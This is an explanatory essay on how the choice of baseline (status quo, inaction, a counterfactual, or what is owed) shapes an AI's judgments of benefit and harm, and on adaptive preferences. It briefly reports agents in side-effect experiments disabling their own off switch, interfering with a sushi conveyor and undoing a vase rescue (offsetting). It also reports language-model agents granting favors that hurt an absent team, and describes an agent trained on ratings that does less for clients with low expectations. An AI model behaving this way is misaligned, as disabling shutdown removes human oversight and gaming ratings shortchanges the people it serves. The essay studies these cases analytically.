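Each of these arguments relies on a first-order value judgment, such as that existing things deserve protection or that breaking an attachment is bad, so none of them makes the AI neutral. A designer who uses such a judgment to justify inertia has to defend it as a value judgment.

### Evidence of status quo bias

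People often stay where they are for no better reason than that they are there. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that the inheritance was a sum of money. Others read that much of it was already in one of the investments on offer, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Options tended to be most popular as the status quo and least popular when something else was the status quo. If a share n of students picked an option in the neutral version, the fitted formulas were

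share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83n

share as an alternative to the status quo = 0.83n.

So if two options would otherwise split the students evenly, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59%. The bias was weaker when people had stronger preferences, which suggests that it matters most for people like the employee. However, the status quo always came first in the list, while the order varied in the neutral version, so some of the effect might come from position.

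Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real health insurance choices at Harvard. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled by 1979 were in the traditional Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with 12% of those who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986. The earlier enrollees could have switched every year, but few did. Some may have had a good reason to stay, since switching could mean changing doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their own doctor, 466 people moved to it from the traditional plan within a year.

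Their evidence on retirement savings is weaker, because new and long-standing members of the same plan divided their money between stocks and bonds in similar ways. But in a survey, only one in three members called their original split an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Most had never changed their split, so many probably still had one they had guessed at.

When someone stays put, it is hard to tell from outside whether she has a bias or an incomplete ranking. Ortoleva assumes status quo bias, along with some standard conditions, and proves that such a person acts just as Bewley described, leaving only for something that is better under every belief in a set. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) models a third possibility, that she has a complete ranking but subtracts a cost for switching, much like Goldin and Reck's as-if cost. In principle, a better offer could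 distinguish a switching cost from an incomplete ranking. If C's security score kept rising, someone with a switching cost would eventually leave A, while someone who followed Bewley's rule would stay as long as C offered less comfort.

Incomplete rankings can't fully explain status quo bias. *Limited attention and status quo bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2017) points out that the bias is more common when people have more options. Under Bewley's rule, a longer list should make people more likely to move, since each new option might be one they prefer to the status quo. Dean and colleagues explain the finding partly by limited attention. An agent that can compare forty funds in a few seconds doesn't need to copy the part of the bias that comes from limited attention.

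### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% kept their unreliable service and fewer than 6% chose the first group's service. It's unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them, though they may have adapted to what they had.

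Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this kind of bias, which they developed for debates about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, she should explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few of the possible levels can have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. If she can't explain it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

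Suppose the agent refuses to raise the employee's rate from 3% to 4% and also refuses to lower it to 2%. If it follows Bewley's rule, it isn't predicting that both changes would make her worse off, so its designer doesn't have to explain how a payroll vendor chose the ideal rate. A rate of 4% gives her more security and less comfort, 2% does the reverse, and her preferences don't rank either above 3%. This is a fair answer to the test, but it would work equally well if the starting rate were 5% or 8%. It therefore gives no reason to prefer 3%, and the designer still has to defend favoring whatever rate the agent happens to find.

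In the double version of the test, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. People offset it with a safe gene therapy whose effects are permanent. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. They argue that if the higher intelligence is welcome in that case, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no poison had ever appeared.

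A faulty payroll system can replace the poison in the example. Suppose it starts to deduct five percentage points less than the form states. To keep the employee at 3%, the agent enters 8%. When the company repairs the system, her actual rate will rise to 8% unless the agent edits the form again. "Change nothing" could now mean keeping her rate at 3% or leaving the form alone, and the agent can't do both. If it leaves the form alone because 8% is fine for her, its designer should explain why it didn't set her rate at 8% from the start. If it changes the form back to 3%, it is treating her old rate as worth restoring.

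Restoring the old rate wouldn't be absurd in the way poisoning the water would be, because it would give her another $200 a month to spend from her $4,000 salary. The double test is therefore less decisive for pensions than for intelligence, which most people would like more of. It can't establish that 8% is better, but it shows that the cautious rule is incomplete, because somebody has to decide what counts as the status quo before an agent can preserve it.

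### Transition costs and risk

One objection to the reversal test is that switching itself can cause problems. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. They answer that these problems occur only once, while the benefits of a better arrangement last. In the pension case, the paperwork is almost no trouble if an agent does it. But the employee may have signed a lease that she couldn't afford after a sudden $200 cut in her monthly pay. That is a good reason to stay at 3% until the lease ends, or to raise the rate gradually, but it doesn't justify staying at 3% for the next thirty years.

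Bostrom and Ord add that the double test already accounts for these costs. When the company repairs the payroll system, leaving the form alone cuts her pay by the same $200 as a deliberate increase would. Anyone who would accept the cut after the repair can't cite it as a reason against the deliberate increase.

The other reply is that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord respond that uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, and that staying put has risks too. An employee who keeps saving 3% may be poor at eighty. Withdrawing pension money early often means paying a penalty, so saving too much this year is harder to undo than saving too little. Defenders of inertia could cite this, but it supports a low rate even for someone who starts at 8%, rather than staying at whatever rate she already has.

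Familiarity is a better argument for the status quo as such. The employee knows she can live on what is left after 3%, but she has never tried living on what is left after 8%. How much this should count depends on how a few tight months now compare with a poor decade later, and her preferences don't settle that comparison.

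## Choosing the baseline for an AI's benefits and harms

Suppose the agent leaves the employee at 3%, and at seventy she asks whether it helped her. Even if everyone agrees on how well off she is by then, they also need something to compare her situation with:

benefit = value of the result − value of the baseline.

A negative benefit is a harm.

### Four baselines and one car crash

One possible baseline is the person's earlier state. It is easy to observe, but using it credits or blames the AI for everything that changed in the meantime, such as a fall in the stock market. Comparing the result with what would have happened without the AI isolates the AI's contribution, but what would have happened has to be estimated. Comparing the result with that of another available act reveals missed opportunities, but it makes most acts look harmful, because something better was usually possible.

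The baseline can also be what the person was owed, which depends on promises, rights and duties. This may differ from what she expects, since someone used to bad treatment may expect very little.

These baselines give different answers in a case from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on the highway eight seconds before they would collide. The system allows a driver ten seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert Bob, who is at the wheel. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less severely than hitting the other car would have. Bob says that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car unhurt.

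Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car. He actually hits the fence, so the result is worth 0.5.

| Baseline | Its value | Benefit to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| His state before the crash | 1 | −0.5 |
| The system does nothing | 0 | +0.5 |
| The system alerts him, and he is as good a driver as he claims | 1 | −0.5 |
| The system alerts him, and he reacts too late | 0 | +0.5 |
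| He was owed a ride without injury | 1 | −0.5 |
| He was owed the best the system could do without him | 0.5 | 0 |

Better data could settle how fast Bob reacts, but not what the manufacturer owed him. Even "without the AI" could mean either that the system did nothing in those eight seconds or that Bob had bought an ordinary car and was watching the road himself.

### Penalties for side effects

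Engineers have to choose a baseline when they want an AI to do its job without ruining things that nobody thought to mention. A robot that earns a reward only for crossing a room quickly may walk straight through a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

total reward = r − β·d(current state, baseline state).

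Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, the robot will walk around the vase, but a robot making an omelette will still break the eggs.

The simplest baseline is the robot's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But under two of the three measures of d they tested, it took the sushi off the belt, which they call interference, because the world could never return to its starting state once the customer had eaten.

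An inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, avoids that problem. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A medical robot with the same baseline could have a reason to cure a patient's fatal disease and then let the patient die.

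Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline called stepwise inaction, which supposes that the agent did everything it actually did except its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so there is nothing to offset. Simply comparing the two states would still miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The researchers therefore compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without.

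This still goes wrong when doing nothing is disastrous. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash, so an agent driving it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but a designer who chooses it has already decided what the car is supposed to do. Krakovna and colleagues admit that it is hard to define such a baseline independently of the task.

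The measure d also requires judgment. One such measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. It gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some than others. The designer must also decide whether to penalize only losses or any change. In a test with an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not. But penalizing any change also discourages improvements.

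*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because it gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing. But this can make doing nothing too attractive. In an experiment in *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the task, ended with a success rate of zero in every run.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem among language-model agents that do favors for each other, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed as traps, a penalty reduced the share of favors that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents that had asked for help fell by the same amount. If the baseline is that nobody does any favors, a refusal never counts as a harm, but an agent's owner who was counting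 on the favor may consider it one.

The people involved could also agree on the baseline beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects relative to either no action or a substitute that a contract specifies. The employee's contract with her agent could specify that leaving the form alone counts as doing nothing. Someone would still have to propose that clause, though, and she might well sign it without having an opinion on it.

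### Counterfactual harm

Krakovna and colleagues measure changes to the world, but a change may not matter to anybody. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures changes in how well off a person is. It starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive, but only Treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

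Let a be the action taken, y the outcome, U the person's utility, and ā a default action chosen for comparison. The harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given a and y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)},

where the sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The maximum ensures that only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm. Benefit is defined the same way for cases in which the default would have been worse. On average, benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility between a and ā.

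| With no treatment as the default | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues suggest maximizing U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the extra weight the agent gives to harm. An agent with any λ above zero prefers Treatment 1. Avoiding harm can also mean giving up little benefit. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the baseline, lowering the dose reduced the improvement in symptoms by 2% and the harm by 90%.

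The results depend on the default action, ā. In another example, Alice has invested $80, with an expected payout of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected payout multiplies the stake by 20. A variance-averse assistant may cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected payout, because Richens and colleagues chose leaving the investment alone as the default. If the default were $80 in cash, leaving the money invested would count as harmful about 42% of the time, because the payout falls below $80 that often.

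Richens and colleagues leave the choice of the default action, ā, to whoever uses the formula. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has merely failed to benefit him, because the natural default is that he gets nothing. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, and keeping them harms him. The formula gives the right answer in both cases only because the person using it already knows what Alice owes Bob.

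*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that observers can partly infer how harmful an AI believes a decision to be, but they too must first specify a default decision.

### When the baseline moves

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes that an action can be better on average and still leave many individuals worse off. One response is to minimize the share of people who do worse than they would under the current standard treatment. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that this rule can lead a hospital to switch treatments repeatedly and end up back at the one it started with. Their example uses imaginary tuberculosis trials with outcomes ranging from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

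| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop lesser drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under two treatments, so a hospital's trials give only a range for the share of patients who do better under one than the other. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment would, so the hospital adopts them as its standard. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones would, so the hospital switches to them. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

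Using the same baseline throughout would prevent the circular ranking, but the ranking would then depend on which baseline was chosen. Weak antibiotics rank last if the baseline is no treatment and first if it is strong antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which doesn't require comparing them with a baseline. But if the numbers from 1 to 6 serve as utilities, all three treatments tie with an average of 3.5.

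In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. They prove that preferences based on such comparisons satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over both actual and counterfactual outcomes. The preferences can become circular when someone reduces them to preferences over actual outcomes alone, in a way that depends on the available options.

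Their proof doesn't determine how much weight harm should get. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would commit no new crime if a judge released them, and 6/7 if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who gives preventing a rearrest half the weight of causing one should release them. With the same weights and probabilities, a player of Russian roulette should prefer a 1/6 chance of death to a 1/7 chance, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues conclude that the right utility function depends on the setting. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) makes the judge's values more explicit, with separate penalties for harm to the public and harm to the arrestee.

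### A default utility from outside

Beckers and colleagues object to comparing every action with a default action, because the default action then can't be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default for this question should be no treatment. That gives the right result, but it means choosing the default after deciding what the question is about.

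Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, a level of well-being d below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms someone if

1. her utility is below d, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

"Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. In Bob's case, if d is 1, the system harmed him but did not strictly harm him compared with doing nothing, since he would have hit the other car. If alerting him was a real option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict. If d is 0.5, the system did not harm him.

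The level d has to come from outside the definition. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d. They see this as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm can then see where they disagree.

That is useful in a courtroom, where both sides can argue about d before the judge decides, but an agent filling in a pension form needs a value for d before it acts. If d is an income of $20,000 a year at seventy, leaving the employee at 3% may harm her. With a lower d, the same choice might not count as harm. Richens and colleagues also argue that the definition is too hard to compute for all but simple models, and that it sometimes counts harmless acts as harmful.

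### Preferences read from the state of the world

The agent could perhaps learn which changes people mind by observing its surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a fragile vase in the middle of Alice's room is still intact, she has probably been walking around it. Similarly, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet.

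Their robot considers many reward functions θ that Alice might have. For each one, it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the room as it now is:

P(present state | θ) = Σ P(past ending in the present state | θ).

It picks the θ that makes the present state most likely and combines this with the reward for its assigned task.

In small simulated worlds, inferring people's preferences from the starting state worked better than penalizing change. A robot with no assigned task saw two apples in a basket and harvested more. Another inferred that Alice wanted her toy train to keep running, so it gave the train a new battery, which the penalties treated as an unwanted side effect. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to cause interference in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. But in one test with a moving train, the robot using this method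 left the train alone, while a robot penalized for any departure from the starting state broke the train to stop it moving.

The method can go wrong when the present state didn't result from choices Alice made to get what she wanted. The robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because it could learn nothing about her wishes from the vase being intact. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues also had to give the robot an accurate model of how the world works and an estimate of how long Alice had been acting. If the robot assumes she had 100 steps to collect those two apples, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples. Someone who lacked the time or money to change her surroundings would also seem content with them.

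An agent that read the pension form this way would mistake the payroll software's 3% for the employee's own wish. Because the method assumes Alice got what she was aiming for, the reward it infers usually favors keeping things as they are.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of the technical restrictions by using learned models instead of handwritten ones. With these models, a simulated robot could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot. But the snapshot came from a robot that was already performing the skill optimally, and few real settings, such as kitchens or pension plans, are already optimal.

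A newer definition of catastrophe makes a similar assumption about the past. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, take as their baseline the value V₀ that the world would have if nobody deployed the agent. They compare it with V⊥, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a randomly scrambled world. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

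V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In the worked example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that achieved only 3.9 would undo half of the present world's advantage over a scrambled one, so η would be 0.5.

This distinguishes a disaster from a broken vase, which comparing with V₀ alone can't do. It works only if V₀ is higher than V⊥, which Marklund and colleagues think is true outside contrived cases, mainly because past human activity has improved the world. But they measure value by the designer's preferences. For a caged hen, human activity may well have made the world worse, in which case undoing it wouldn't be a catastrophe.

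### Pareto improvements and bargaining

When an AI's actions affect several people, a natural rule is to allow only Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Applying the rule requires a baseline for "worse off", usually what each person has now, so the rule is less neutral about who deserves what than it seems.

Suppose a farm upstream takes 90 of a river's 100 units of water, and a farm downstream gets the other 10. An AI system finds a way to save water, which raises the total to 110. If it may only make Pareto improvements, the upstream farm must get between 90 and 100 units, and the downstream farm between 10 and 20. This rules out an equal split, however the farms got their original shares.

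Bargaining theory has its own baseline, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties pick the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. If each farm values every unit of water equally and they would otherwise continue as before, the AI maximizes

(x − 90)(y − 10), where x + y = 110.

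The upstream farm gets 95 units and the downstream farm gets 15. If the law instead gave each farm 50 units when talks failed, the same formula would give each of them 55. Nash's formula treats both farms alike, but it takes the disagreement point (what each farm gets if talks fail) as given, and most of the inequality in the first deal comes from that point.

### Status quo neutrality in law

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working hours. Sunstein's 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" is a well-known account of what was wrong with that era's decisions. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, summarizes its argument that the Justices' main mistake was their choice of baseline, rather than being too ready to overrule legislators. On this view, they regarded the market under the common law (the rules judges had built up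 about property and contracts) as part of nature and measured new laws against it, so a law that helped workers looked like a departure from neutrality.

Sunstein replies that law created the market order too. An essay criticizing him in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his claim that government rules "constitute" the distribution of wealth "in the first instance". Leaving that distribution alone is therefore not neutral, and anyone who uses it as a baseline has to justify that choice. Bernstein notes that scholars still argue about what the Court's error was, but the point about baselines doesn't depend on the history. The upstream farm can take 90 units only because the law allows it, so an AI that protects those 90 units is relying on a legal rule that the downstream farm might dispute.

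People's preferences are partly products of past laws. Critics worry that if officials are allowed to discount both the status quo and the preferences formed under it, they could replace democratic decisions with their own. A company that chose baselines for millions of users would raise the same concern.

The status quo also has a practical defense, since people need a common reference point to reach any agreement. If the upstream farm insists on at least 90 units and the downstream farm on at least 55, no division of 110 can satisfy both. Present holdings always add up to what exists, so they never create this problem, and everyone can observe them. People have also made plans around them, such as planting an orchard that needs the water.

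This is a good reason to want a shared baseline, but not a reason to choose the status quo in particular, since a split of 50 units each also adds up to 100. Two facts favor the status quo. The farms don't have to agree on it before they start, and the upstream farm can refuse to talk about anything else. The downstream farm may accept 15 units because that is better than 10, without accepting that the starting point was fair. An AI that reports the deal as a benefit to both farms is right relative to the status quo, and should say which baseline it used.

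### Flourishing instead of the absence of harm

An agent whose only goal is to avoid harm can always succeed by taking the default action. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) criticize much alignment research for aiming only to avoid harm, which steers systems away from bad behavior but leaves them in a large region that is merely "not-unsafe". They compare this with the long period in which psychology studied mental illness much more than what makes a life go well. They want AI systems to be safe and also to actively support flourishing, which includes health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships.

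This baseline is more demanding. If the employee could have a secure old age and her agent leaves her at 3%, the agent may have done nothing wrong by a standard concerned only with harm, since she is no worse off than before. But she is worse off than she could have been. The proposal can therefore count a missed opportunity as a failure, though it needs a fuller account of what is good for people. Preventing serious injuries is less controversial than deciding whether a bigger apartment now contributes more to a good life than a bigger pension later, and research on flourishing is unlikely to settle that choice the same way for everyone.

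Laukkonen and colleagues recognize the danger of paternalism, so they argue that users should choose their own targets. Some users could ask for a system that simply follows instructions, and others for one that holds them to their long-term goals. The researchers distinguish this "consented guidance" from a target that experts impose.

Choosing a target works well for someone who has decided to save more and knows she tends to put it off. But the employee has no view about how to weigh security against space, so she may have no view about which target her agent should pursue. If the settings page preselects one, she will probably keep it.

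## Preferences adapted to poor circumstances

An AI can satisfy a person's settled preference and still serve her badly. Suppose the employee had answered at once that 3% was plenty, because nobody in her family had ever managed to retire and she didn't expect to either. Her agent could have entered that rate without having to choose one for her, and she might still have been destitute at eighty.

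Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has changed to fit limited options. Many think such preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has them. They disagree about why, but each explanation relies on a standard outside the preference itself.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox as a model of people who stop wanting what they can't have. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in doing so. Elster adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, the instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance, because any outcome would satisfy them.

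For Elster, the fault lies in how the preference formed. The fox's mind changed without his control or awareness, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This objection doesn't apply to someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, or to someone who has tried grapes and dislikes them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that unconscious adaptation undermines autonomy, and traces the problem to covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. If the fox realized that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would struggle to keep believing it.

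This standard concerns how people should form their preferences, and leaves open what they should prefer. Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, objects that it rules out too many changes in what people want. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Nobody deliberately plans such changes, and most people are better off for them. Elster was thinking of cases like feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that feudalism differs from the opera case because people have a right to equality and no right to a singing career. Elster would need an account of what people are entitled to in order to separate the two cases, and he doesn't give one.

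### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen is concerned with people who lack something basic and don't want it, either because they have always gone without or because others told them it wasn't for them. Unlike the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, they may never have wanted it.

One of his examples is a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Of the widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows tended to have especially poor nutrition and health. If the groups were the same size, an AI system that sent nurses to whoever reported poor health would have sent them to about 18 widowers for every widow. Some of the widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain. In that case their answers had adapted without their wishes changing, but the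 system would still have sent nurses to the wrong people.

Sen considers an adapted preference defective because it leaves a person content without something she needs. This judgment requires a view about which goods are basic. Sen never endorsed a fixed list, but Nussbaum thinks he relies on one implicitly, since he doesn't worry about short men who give up on professional basketball.

Nussbaum offers a list of "central capabilities", things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length and being safe from violence. She applies it to women she met in India. Jayamma didn't complain about working at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women without reliable clean water apparently felt no anger about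 their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it differently. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

On Nussbaum's account, these women placed too little value on capabilities that matter whether or not anyone wants them. Some had to see first that their situation was bad, and then that they had a right to a better one. She still gives weight to what people want. The women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and wouldn't have gone back, and she counts this in favor of the changes. Her list of capabilities also protects only the opportunity to use them, so a woman with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

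In her 2011 book on the subject, Serene Khader uses a less detailed standard. She is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader thinks a vague and minimal notion of flourishing is enough. Vagueness makes it easier for people from different cultures to agree, but it would also limit what an agent could do with the test. Destitution at eighty surely conflicts with basic flourishing, so the agent could question a preference for 3%, but it couldn't use the test to choose between 6% and 8%.

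### Equal ratings for unequal help

Low expectations can distort an AI's measured performance even without any dispute about flourishing. Suppose an employer owes two cleaners, Rosa and Claire, $1,200 each in overtime, and each asks an AI agent to recover it. Rosa has never known anyone to win such a claim and expects to get $100. Claire's last employer paid her promptly when she complained, so she expects $900. Afterward they rate the agent from 0 to 10, and their ratings follow the formula

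rating = 5 + (amount recovered − amount expected) / $100.

| | Rosa | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Owed | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Expected | $100 | $900 |
| Recovered | $300 | $1,100 |
| Rating | 7 | 7 |
| Still unpaid | $900 | $100 |

The agent gave each woman a benefit of $200, measured against what she expected. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the agent served the women equally well.

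The problem gets worse if the developer trains the agent on those ratings. Suppose each letter to the employer recovers $100, and the developer rewards the agent for reaching a rating of 7 with as few letters as possible. The agent will write eleven letters for Claire and stop after three for Rosa. If it can send only 33 letters in total, it can get a 7 from eleven clients like Rosa but only three like Claire. Low expectations could therefore lead the agent to favor poorer clients while recovering only $300 for each of them.

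The agent recovered 25% of what the employer owed Rosa and 92% of what it owed Claire, so comparing the results with the amounts owed would reveal the difference. This comparison is possible because the law sets those amounts. It is harder when a woman asks for career advice and mentions only cleaning jobs. An agent that finds her one has done what she asked, and no law determines how much more it should have suggested.

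### Would they take more if they could?

Rosa's expectations are low, but nothing in the example implies that her preferences have adapted. She would surely rather have $1,200 than $300. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that nearly all the women discussed in this debate likewise have low expectations rather than adapted preferences.

Baber separates preferring something from desiring it. A desire, as the critics use the word, is something a person feels, such as a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information, and a person can have it without feeling anything. Someone on a diet may lose her craving for cheese but still prefer it to tofu, because she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight. The fox likewise preferred grapes all along, and would show it by jumping for them once they came within reach.

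Vasanti's ranking, as Baber reconstructs it, was:

1. a home and no beatings
2. a home and occasional beatings
3. no home and no beatings.

Vasanti preferred the first option but believed it was unavailable, so she chose the second. When she left, her family took her back, so the first option was available after all, and she chose it. Her ranking of the two never had to change. Jayamma, too, would have taken a better job if offered one. She saw how things went for women like her, concluded that she had no chance, and saved herself the frustration.

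If Baber is right, a preference-based theory can explain why these women were badly off without using a list of capabilities. On this view, they were getting options they themselves ranked low, and clean water or a better job would have given them something they ranked higher.

For contrast, Baber describes the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and several defended their captors after the police freed the hostages. These people did not take a better option when they got the chance, so their preferences had probably changed. Baber thinks such cases are rare.

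Baber's explanation fits Vasanti better than it fits the women in Andhra Pradesh. Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about what Jayamma thought, but Baber is speculating too. The government program told the women what was available and also encouraged them to see their lives differently, so their later protests could reflect either new information or new values. Surveys about domestic violence are ambiguous in the same way. In Nigeria, the share of women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules rather than their own opinions, and that they learned from schooling and the media that other rules exist. She may be right, but the share would also have fallen if the women had changed their minds.

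Baber also assumes that for any two situations, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This assumption is harmless when the choice is between clean and dirty water. But Jayamma, whose husband spent his earnings on himself and left her to support the children, might have been unable to rank a fairer share of the money with months of quarrels against peace at home without it. If so, she had no hidden preference for an agent to satisfy.

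Baber's argument, even if entirely right, defends only one idea of what well-being is. But an AI system has to work from evidence, such as requests, ratings, complaints and past choices. Jayamma didn't complain and kept turning up for work, so a system trained on such data would classify her as content. It would have to offer her a better job to detect that she wanted one.

### Adaptations worth keeping

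Others think adaptation is often good. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who moves from a city to a village might lose interest in the theater and take up gardening. Her preference fits her options, but an agent that kept suggesting she must secretly miss the theater would be wrong and annoying. Bruckner's test is whether the person herself endorses the preference.

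Asking people whether they endorse their preferences works for the gardener. It is less reliable for people who have learned to think little of themselves, because they may endorse their low expectations too. Nussbaum begins with a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife explains why she never minded the squalor of the women's quarters: "To those with low self-regard, neglect does not seem unjust". She might well have said that she endorsed her modest wants if someone had asked her.

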